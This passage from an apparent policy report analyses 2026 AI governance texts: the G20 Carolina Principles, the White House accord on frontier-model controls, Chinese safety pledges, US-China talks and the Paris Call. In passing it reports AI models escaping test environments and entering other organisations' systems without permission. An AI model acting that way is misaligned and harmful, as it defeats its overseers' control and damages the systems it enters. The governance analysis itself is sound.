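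Some people at the meeting wanted governments to do more. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked them by video to set up safety tests for AI systems. The principles are closer to the view of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who told reporters that governments should regulate actual harm and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone.

The accompanying ministerial statement from the G20 (2026) does discuss AI, mostly in connection with public services, job training, copyright and technical standards. It says that flexible policies can maximise the benefits of technology "while protecting our peoples from risks", but it doesn't specify any danger from frontier models. It also affirms that consumers, through competition, will determine which models best meet their needs. Henna Virkkunen, who represented the European Commission, said after the meeting that governments should prepare together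 for threats such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models. She added that it was difficult for so many countries to agree on such a topic.

### Whether the whole G20 has adopted them

Lutnick said that all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, and Business Standard named China and Russia among the supporters. But South Africa probably had no opportunity to endorse them. SABC News' *Lamola criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings* (2026) reports that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, complained that month about the country's exclusion from G20 meetings in the United States.

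The principles are attributed to "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill" rather than to every member. When Britain published the accompanying G20 statement, it likewise attributed it to the ministers who had met in North Carolina. The G20's 21 members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. South Africa belongs to the African Union but has kept its own seat in the G20, so if it was absent, at most 20 of the 21 members endorsed the principles.

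South Africa's absence differs from those in Paris because the United States, as host, excluded it. Russia supported the principles but challenged the exclusion. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, argued that holding the presidency did not entitle the United States to decide which members could take part, according to SABC News' *Russia challenges US over South Africa's exclusion from G20* (2026).

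G20 leaders had not adopted the principles by early December 2026. Business Standard reported in September that the leaders would consider formally adopting them at their December summit, which HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20* says is in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the American list of participants leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, which isn't a member. The leaders' approval would give the text more authority but would not bring in South Africa.

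### Whether breadth weakens a declaration

Barrett's distinction between broad, shallow agreements and narrow, deep ones suggests that hosts gain signatories by asking for less. The New Delhi declaration fits this best because it has the most adherents, including both countries that refused to sign in Paris, and calls for almost no government action on frontier risk. The Seoul leaders' declaration partly fits because it had the fewest adherents and helped produce a working network of safety institutes.

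The Seoul leaders said less about the dangers of AI than the much larger group of governments at Bletchley, which included China. The ministers who met in Seoul a day later represented almost as many governments as had met at Bletchley, and their statement described the risks in more detail than either earlier text. China's absence may have made that easier, although nothing in the public record shows that China objected to the passages on risk.

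Paris is a more serious exception. Its statement committed signatories to little, yet the United States and Britain, which had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, did not sign it. The United States disliked the text's direction, and Britain wanted more substance on security. A host can weaken a text to win over a government that finds it too demanding, but that doesn't help with a government that wants a different text.

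The Carolina Principles have only about twenty adherents but address AI risk the least of these declarations. The number of adherents is a poor measure of breadth here, because a text that has to suit the United States, China, Russia and the European Union may need more compromise than one that fifty like-minded states sign. The United States, as host, was asking governments to regulate less, so the principles are not a diluted safety declaration. Its own demand was still diluted, and the final text dropped the objection to new institutions. The usual claim that broader agreement weakens a text therefore seems to hold for this negotiation, although the demand that was weakened was for less regulation.

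A change of government in Washington may explain the declining attention to frontier risk better than the number of governments involved does. Bletchley and Chapel Hill each brought together between twenty and thirty governments, including the United States and China, but the Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophe while the Chapel Hill one did not mention AI. The Trump administration took office between the two, in January 2025, and the Paris, New Delhi and Carolina texts that followed all say less about frontier risk than Bletchley did, regardless of how many governments backed them. France and India also chose to focus on sustainability and access, so American policy can't be the only cause. With so few declarations, nobody can fully separate these influences. But Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm imposed no duty on any government, so repeating it would have committed later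 signatories to very little. The warning probably disappeared more because of what the hosts and the United States wanted to discuss than because of the need to attract more signatures.

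## The White House accord and the pledges of Chinese developers

The United States and China both stay out of some international codes, but leading developers in each country have signed domestic pledges. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.

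### The four layers of the accord

President Trump signed the accord alongside executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of control.

The company's internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team, and the outside auditor or evaluator.

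Infosecurity Magazine connects the clause about hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

The outside auditor is the most significant addition, since the Seoul commitments only ask companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are meant to do, so an auditor could approve weak controls that work as designed.

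ISO 14001 has a similar limitation, because its auditors examine how a factory manages its environmental effects rather than how much it pollutes. But those auditors apply one published standard and can withhold a certificate, whereas the accord has no certificate and its signatories have not yet written a common standard.

### What the accord omits

The accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing models. Its four layers include no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, so a company could carry out all four and still release a model its own auditor considered unsafe.

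Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some audit results private. A detailed account of a weakness would help attackers, and staff may speak more frankly to an auditor whose report stays inside the company. But a company could publish a summary that leaves out such details. Secrecy is also riskier in AI than in many industries, because the victims of an incident may not be able to report it. PYMNTS notes that some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during tests never noticed.

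The accord doesn't give the government a role in checking either. In June 2026 Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" with the accord, towards what Trump called self-policing. The accord does not cancel the June scheme, so a company could take part in both.

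Trump called the accord morally binding. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but said they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them.

### Deadlines for the signatories

On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates that the White House announced:

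| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. The companies had signed more than two months earlier with no deadline for hiring an auditor, so they had little to do at first. Announcing a process is the only one of these steps that has to be public. Companies could hire auditors without naming them, which would leave outsiders unable to judge whether the auditors were independent.

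The board committees may also not be fully independent. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors, so a committee would be in a weak position to delay a model against his wishes.

Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring says the force will consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is due around the deadline for the board committees.

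### The American position at the United Nations

A week before signing the accord, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country was wholly opposed to any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The Korea Times' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence,' rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he also compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he does not accept. According to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, he said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

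On the same day, 20 countries including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey said in a statement that frontier models pose serious risks if governments and developers don't manage them properly. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Neither the United States nor China joined the statement. Few leading developers are based in these 20 countries, so a body limited to them could verify very little.

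According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States had made much the same argument at the previous year's General Assembly, when it favoured national control and cooperation with like-minded countries.

The United States does accept some international texts. It belongs to the Hiroshima Friends Group, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and hosted the meeting that produced the Carolina Principles. None of these gives an international body authority over American companies. Developers take on more under the accord than governments do under any of the three, so the administration's objection seems to be as much about who holds authority as about safety checks. A convener who wants American support would therefore do better to drop a proposed institution than a proposed test.

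The companies don't fully share their government's view. The Korea Times reports that AI companies were increasingly asking for global coordination on safety, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due to address the Security Council the day after Trump's speech.

### Why companies that reject foreign codes signed

All six signatories had already accepted the Seoul commitments, five at the summit in May 2024 and Nvidia in February 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed the EU's code in full. Meta's and xAI's signatures most need explaining, because Meta refused the EU code and xAI accepted only one of its chapters.

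Meta had objected that the EU code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the law. The accord has four short clauses, lets each company design its own controls and does not require companies to send documents to a regulator. It also omits copyright, the subject of xAI's strongest complaint about the EU code. Both companies could therefore sign the accord without giving up their objections to the code.

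The accord may also help the signatories avoid stricter rules. Calls for regulation had grown after the summer's incidents. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Like the chemical companies behind Responsible Care, the signatories have a shared reputation to repair. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

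An American company also has more reason to please the White House than to please a foreign summit host. The US government buys its products, decides which chips it can export and can order it to suspend a model, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. None of the companies has said that this influenced its decision, but it very likely did.

Signing together probably helped as well. Zuckerberg stressed that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the controls, so none of the six would accept restrictions that its closest American rivals avoided. But Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord, although both signed at Seoul and have published safety frameworks.

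The accord therefore adds no developers to those that signed at Seoul. It adds an outside auditor and a board committee to what six of them had already promised, but omits the Seoul thresholds and the promise to hold back a model.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its commitments in December 2024. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises commitments on six subjects: teams for safety and risk management, rigorous model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, greater transparency, and safety research.

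The seventeen signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, according to AGORA, and AI Frontiers also lists DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Alibaba are particularly important because neither has signed the Seoul commitments or the EU code. Unlike the American accord, the Chinese commitments extend the total coverage of voluntary codes.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the Seoul organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit because they considered China's participation critical. Only Zhipu signed at the time, but Carnegie thinks the poor response did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. Seven months later, a Chinese organisation got seventeen signatures for a similar text.

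The most likely explanation is that the invitation came from within China. Signing a British and South Korean text is politically risky for a Chinese company if its own government has not endorsed the process, and China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul. Declining an invitation from a body linked to the industry ministry carries a different risk. China also has binding rules for AI services offered to the public, including security assessments, so its developers already deal with regulators who can block a product. It is hard to know how freely companies sign a pledge under these conditions. The president's presence and the threat of regulation raise the same doubt, to a lesser degree, about the American accord.

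### Follow-up in China

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, CAICT released the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. According to a Chinese news report by 汪 (2025), *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, the framework builds on the 2024 text and adds two subjects, international cooperation on safety governance and the prevention of risks from frontier AI. CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure, testing and verification.

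Companies do not appear to have signed the framework when it came out. Defenders of the Chinese process argue that this is not a failure, because the framework set out further work on the existing pledge rather than a second pledge. They also point out that in July 2025, about seven months after signing the original commitments, DeepSeek and other companies disclosed how they had carried them out.

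That would be faster reporting than under the Seoul commitments, whose Chinese signatories had published no safety frameworks by the end of 2025. It also suggests that Chinese companies are more willing to report to a domestic body than to a foreign audience. The disclosures are self-reported, however, and don't establish that the pledge led any developer to test a model more carefully or delay a release.

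The China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions had launched around the Paris summit of February 2025, hosted the conference's session on safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that the association's founders presented it as China's counterpart to other governments' safety institutes. Foreign institutes could eventually compare test methods with such a body.

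### China's offers to other governments

China also recruits governments, mainly through the United Nations and by offering help with development. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, proposing that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. It passed without a vote, with more than 140 states as sponsors and the support of the United States. China and Zambia then set up a group of friends at the UN to promote this work.

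In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. A year later Xi again called for cooperation and argued that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

These proposals appeal most to states without a leading developer because they promise training, infrastructure and an equal voice. Japan's Friends Group also offers training, but few African governments have joined it, and most members had no say in the Hiroshima text. A government can accept help from both, just as Thailand and Senegal joined both the US-led Artemis Accords and the Chinese-led lunar research station.

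However, China's diplomacy, like the Friends Group, does not bring any frontier developer under a safety code. China's preference for the UN also does not mean that it will accept outside checks, since it did not join the 20 countries that proposed an institution that could enable verification.

### The three pledges compared

| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Chinese commitments of 2024 |
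|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets and publishes its own | None | Not among the six subjects |
| Holding back a model | Promised if risk stays above the thresholds | Not promised | Not among the six subjects |
| Testing | Before release, and during training "as appropriate" | Monitoring during training and deployment | Rigorous testing of models |
| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and resources | Internal team and board committee | Safety and risk management teams |
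| Outside checks | Company explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Independent auditor or evaluator | Not among the six subjects |
| Publication | Safety framework | No duty to publish audits | Greater transparency |

AI Frontiers judges that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul text. That is fair for testing, internal organisation and transparency, but AGORA's summary of the Chinese text contains nothing like Seoul's promise to hold back a model. The 2025 framework narrows the gap by adding frontier risks, although a general pledge to prevent a risk is less demanding than a pledge that names the point at which a company must stop.

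All three texts clearly share only two subjects, testing and internal responsibility. Most large developers would probably do some of both without a pledge. The more demanding clauses each appear in only one text, with thresholds in the Seoul commitments and the independent auditor in the American accord.

### Whether national pledges fragment the field

National pledges could make an international code harder to achieve. A company that has signed one can cite it when criticized, and a government can argue that it already has a policy. The accord's signatories will also meet regularly to write standards and best practices. If Chinese developers do the same separately, each group may become attached to its own methods, and later negotiators would have to persuade one of them to change.

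More fundamentally, a national pledge gives a company no assurance about its foreign rivals. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because competitors might not pause. The accord could reassure Anthropic about Google or Meta if the companies shared audit results, but none of them would learn anything about DeepSeek from it, and Chinese developers learn equally little about the American companies.

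The more hopeful reading is that similar clauses make it easier to agree on a common text. A developer that already has a safety team and tests its models can accept an international version of those duties without changing much. The Chinese commitments also followed a foreign example closely enough to suggest that a code can influence developers that haven't signed it. On this reading, the Seoul organisers achieved more in China than their list of signatories suggests.

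The two readings partly concern different clauses. Negotiators could combine the American and Chinese texts on testing and internal teams fairly easily, but the result would be the shallow kind of agreement that Downs and colleagues warned about, which companies keep because it changes little. The clauses that would change more require each side to trust the other's evidence. An American auditor's report could supply some of that evidence if the company let foreigners read it and the auditor used a method they accepted, but neither pledge provides for this.

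The pledges are therefore a better basis for a code about testing methods than for a mutual promise to hold back dangerous models. They probably do little to make such a promise less likely, because the rivalry between the two countries was already the main obstacle.

### What the US-China dialogue has added

The two governments have begun to talk directly. When Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

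Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

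Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends President Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The new promise may prove valuable, but it applies to armed forces and not to a company testing a commercial model.

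Trump also said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a notable change from his UN speech. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It reports that Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

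The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This rivalry makes it harder for either side to reveal how its best models perform in tests.

The incident channel seems the most achievable part of the plan. China rejects the Hague Code but exchanges launch notices with Russia under a bilateral agreement, so it may also prefer a direct arrangement on AI to a code with many members. To send an alert, a government has to share information, which is much easier than restraining a developer.

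But an AI incident, unlike a rocket launch, may not be visible from outside. The American government can warn China that a model has escaped its test environment only if it knows about the escape. Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor report their findings to the company's board. None of the accord's four layers requires the company to inform the authorities, though other rules may.

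## The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

France and five other governments signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies and four civil-society bodies. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to unite companies behind a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Sixteen companies had already made joint promises at Seoul in 2024, but governments adopted separate texts there. In Paris, developers and governments signed the same document, and each group made its own promises.

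### From Évian to Paris

The contacts behind the Call date from the G7 summit in Évian, where leaders had a working lunch with AI executives on 17 June. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to SecurityWeek. The American order suspending Anthropic's newest models, issued a few days earlier, added to European distrust of American dominance in AI and probably strengthened the case for rules that other countries help to write.

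On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took the next step by launching a joint statement, which appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories were responding to cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission.

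Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the statement's supporters wanted companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The statement asked UN members to explore an international institution for standards and verification. Neither the United States nor China joined it.

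The Finnish press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries signed the call. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

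The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures. That is fair, since they wanted mandatory tests, but their statement itself is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. No developer was a party to it, so the companies had not agreed to the leaders' demands.

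France was not on the September list, but President Macron was pursuing similar aims. The day before the launch, he met Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on the French islands of Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon. They agreed that leading AI nations must work together on governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. Carney had also been discussing a "technology stability" board to regulate AI with other leaders, Karadeglija reported. At the United Nations two days later, Macron argued that countries should be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors" (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

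Several future signatories briefed the Security Council on 23 September. Altman asked for common ways to measure capabilities and for fast, accurate incident reports. Amodei wanted systems for evaluating models and verifying compliance, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Canadian non-profit LawZero, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

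France gave only a few days' notice of the November meeting. Japan's government was notified late the week before, according to the news agency Jiji Press. About fifty people took part, some in Paris and others by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone; US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; executives from seven companies; and representatives of the UN and the OECD, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

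### What the adherents promise

The text France published, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), opens with the signatories' shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The commitments that follow fall into three groups: those for developers, those for governments and those for everyone.

Developers of advanced models promise to disclose their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks to the public. They also agree to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, to build ways of shutting the models down, and to strengthen internal oversight. The promise on independent experts is firmer than the one in the Seoul text. But BetaKit describes it as permitting "some" independent testing, and a company could satisfy it with either a short visit or months of access.

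The shutdown promise is also narrower than it may sound, because a developer can keep it by building the means to stop a model without agreeing when to use them. ABC Color's detailed account of the Call mentions no threshold at which a company must hold a model back, whereas the Seoul commitments went further on this point.

Policy makers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, in order to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. Liability could change developers' conduct more than any other part of the Call, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a financial reason to prevent it. But a government could clarify liability by limiting it, which would give companies certainty while leaving victims less protected.

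Governments also plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These could reveal information that a company leaves out of its own disclosures. But most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which has not signed, so a signatory such as Norway can keep their names secret but can't protect their jobs.

Governments, developers and researchers share the third group of commitments. They will establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk, drawing on the network of government safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit and has since changed its name. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a public repository, using a standard format.

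The repository could be the most useful part of the Call. Its standard format should make companies easier to compare than their Hiroshima reports did. Global News adds that it could give a clearer picture than the cryptic warnings companies often issue about their own models. How much appears in the repository will depend on who decides what is sensitive. If each developer decides for itself, the least flattering results are the most likely to be left out.

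The signatories also intend to improve early warnings and notification of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. This is a much smaller step than the verification institution the Nordic leaders had asked UN members to explore. The September statement's mandatory tests likewise became a voluntary promise to allow evaluation. In exchange, some of the companies concerned accepted the text.

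### Who signed

Canada's prime minister's office published the first list of adherents, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) and Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) both reproduce:

| Kind of adherent | First signatories |
|---|---|
| States (6) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
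| Companies (10) | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil-society bodies (4) | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The list remains open, and the longer list of governments that Government.nl posted on 10 November includes Sierra Leone.

Global News mistakenly named Japan among the governments that endorsed the Call. Japan is not on the Canadian list, and its government confirmed on 10 November that it had decided not to sign. Ziegler (2026) also reports this in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. The error probably arose because Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and spoke in favour of cooperation.

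Of the first six governments to sign, all but France had also backed the Nordic statement in September. Fifteen of the twenty countries behind that statement were not among the first signatories in Paris, even though the Paris text was less demanding and milder texts usually attract more governments. The most likely explanation is that the leaders of those fifteen countries were not at the meeting, and a government can rarely approve a declaration within days. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the European Union had no official representative there either, although von der Leyen had signed in September.

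Of the companies that signed, only Cohere and Mistral are headquartered in a country on the first list. Sakana AI, based in Tokyo, and Synthesia, based in London, signed although their governments did not, as did the American companies. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, and neither country was on the first list. A government's absence therefore doesn't necessarily keep its companies out of a code.

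### Those who took part without signing

Macron said afterwards that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on evaluation, alerts and the responsibility of developers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). That claim is too broad, because several participants made no commitments.

Japan gave the clearest explanation. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the government was still considering its response in light of international discussions and should not prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Takaichi had told the meeting that there were various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different kinds of supervision. She also promised to encourage other countries to use the Hiroshima process effectively and to host an AI summit in Japan soon.

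Japan therefore seems to share most of the Call's aims. It may have been reluctant to endorse a French text that partly overlaps with its own code, especially while it was reviewing its AI law. With so little notice, officials also had hardly any time to study the wording. Takaichi had faced criticism at home for missing a G7 video conference in October, which gave her a reason to attend whatever she thought of the declaration.

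Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the call with President Macron and thanked him for his work on international cooperation. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) does not mention Britain signing or refusing to sign the Paris Call. Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and pointed to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A government about to seek agreement on its own text has some reason not to commit to another, though Burnham's office has not given this reason.

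Bessent's attendance shows that the administration was willing to listen, but it is only a weak endorsement, and the United States has not joined the list since. The UN and the OECD also took part, but the Call relies on governments, developers and researchers to carry out its commitments.

### Google, Meta, the United States and China

Neither Google nor Meta seems to have publicly explained why it did not sign. It is also unclear whether they were at the meeting, because published accounts name only four of the seven companies that took part (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI).

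Google's absence is harder to explain than Meta's, though any explanation of either is a guess. The head of Google DeepMind had attended the Évian lunch, and Google accepted the EU's code in full despite its complaints about European rules. Because Google is already bound by that code and the law behind it, the contents of the Call are unlikely to be the only reason for its absence. It may have needed more than a few days to clear the text, or may have preferred to wait for a declaration that its own government supports. Meta rejected the EU code as too broad and uncertain, and could make similar complaints about the Call's undefined duties on independent evaluation.

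The American government gave no specific reason either, but its refusal fits its general opposition to international control. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios of the White House urged governments to develop their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Parts of the Call, such as a common format for test results, fit that approach. A new international mechanism for responding to incidents fits it less well, although signatories have only agreed to study one.

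China has not explained its absence, and it is unknown whether France invited it. The French presidency named no Chinese official among the participants. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that countries needed stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, so China's absence from the Call is hard to attribute to a dislike of its subject. China has generally preferred to work through the United Nations, where it has more influence over the text than it would in Paris.

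### How much frontier development the Call covers

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the Call's coverage of frontier AI development. Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, which also train large models, signed too. Leading developers that did not sign include Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Call, whereas seven had signed the Seoul commitments.

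The Call's coverage must be well below Seoul's, because it adds no leading developer to the Seoul list and lacks several that were on it. But SecurityWeek names three company heads at Évian, and two of them lead companies that signed, so the Call covers a substantial part of development at the very frontier. Among the governments on the first list, only France and Canada have a developer anywhere near the frontier.

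Because of these gaps, a hospital or ministry that consults the repository will be able to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, but perhaps not with Google's. OpenAI could also lose customers to Google by publishing a weakness that Google's models share but Google has not disclosed. The companies that opposed a ranking of Hiroshima reports had less to fear, since the ranking would have included only companies that reported.

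The disadvantage is still much smaller than the lost business that made the code in the five-developer example unravel. Publishing evaluations costs money and may be embarrassing, but the developer can keep selling its model. A disclosure code can therefore survive without some key parties, whereas a mutual promise to stop probably can't.

### Whether the promises are credible

The French announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the Call and no penalties for breaking it, as Libnanews noted. Florian Martin-Bariteau's objection that such texts fail without regulators to follow them up is somewhat persuasive here. The OECD collects reports under the Hiroshima code, and Austria serves as secretariat for the Hague Code, but so far nobody has publicly taken responsibility for building the Paris repository or for following up with developers that submit nothing to it.

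The companies had also asked for much of what they signed. Altman's requests to the Security Council for common standards and rapid incident reports are both in the Call. This makes the signatories more likely to keep their word, but it also suggests that the Call requires little they didn't already want. Downs and colleagues identified the same problem in treaties with excellent compliance. Amodei's harder requests, for verification and a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, do not appear in ABC Color's account.

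The signatories may not demand much of one another. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the Call, according to Global News. Canada and Germany are also jointly investing up to $300 million in Bengio and LawZero's development of safe AI, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). These investments may be sensible, but the first gives the Canadian government a financial interest in one of the companies whose promises it might have to question, and the second gives LawZero a reason to stay on good terms with Canada.

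The Call has more force for companies that sell in Europe, because EU law already backs similar duties with fines for models that pose systemic risk. Seven of the Call's ten company signatories (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had also signed the EU's code in full. The Call could extend some of the benefit to Canada, Norway and Bahrain, which have no vote on the EU's rules. This is a real gain for them, though most of the pressure on companies would still come from the EU.

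The clearest early sign that companies had changed their conduct would be evaluation results in the repository that they had not published elsewhere. If the repository contains only links to existing safety reports, the Call will have improved access to information but produced little new information.

### The case for starting with the willing

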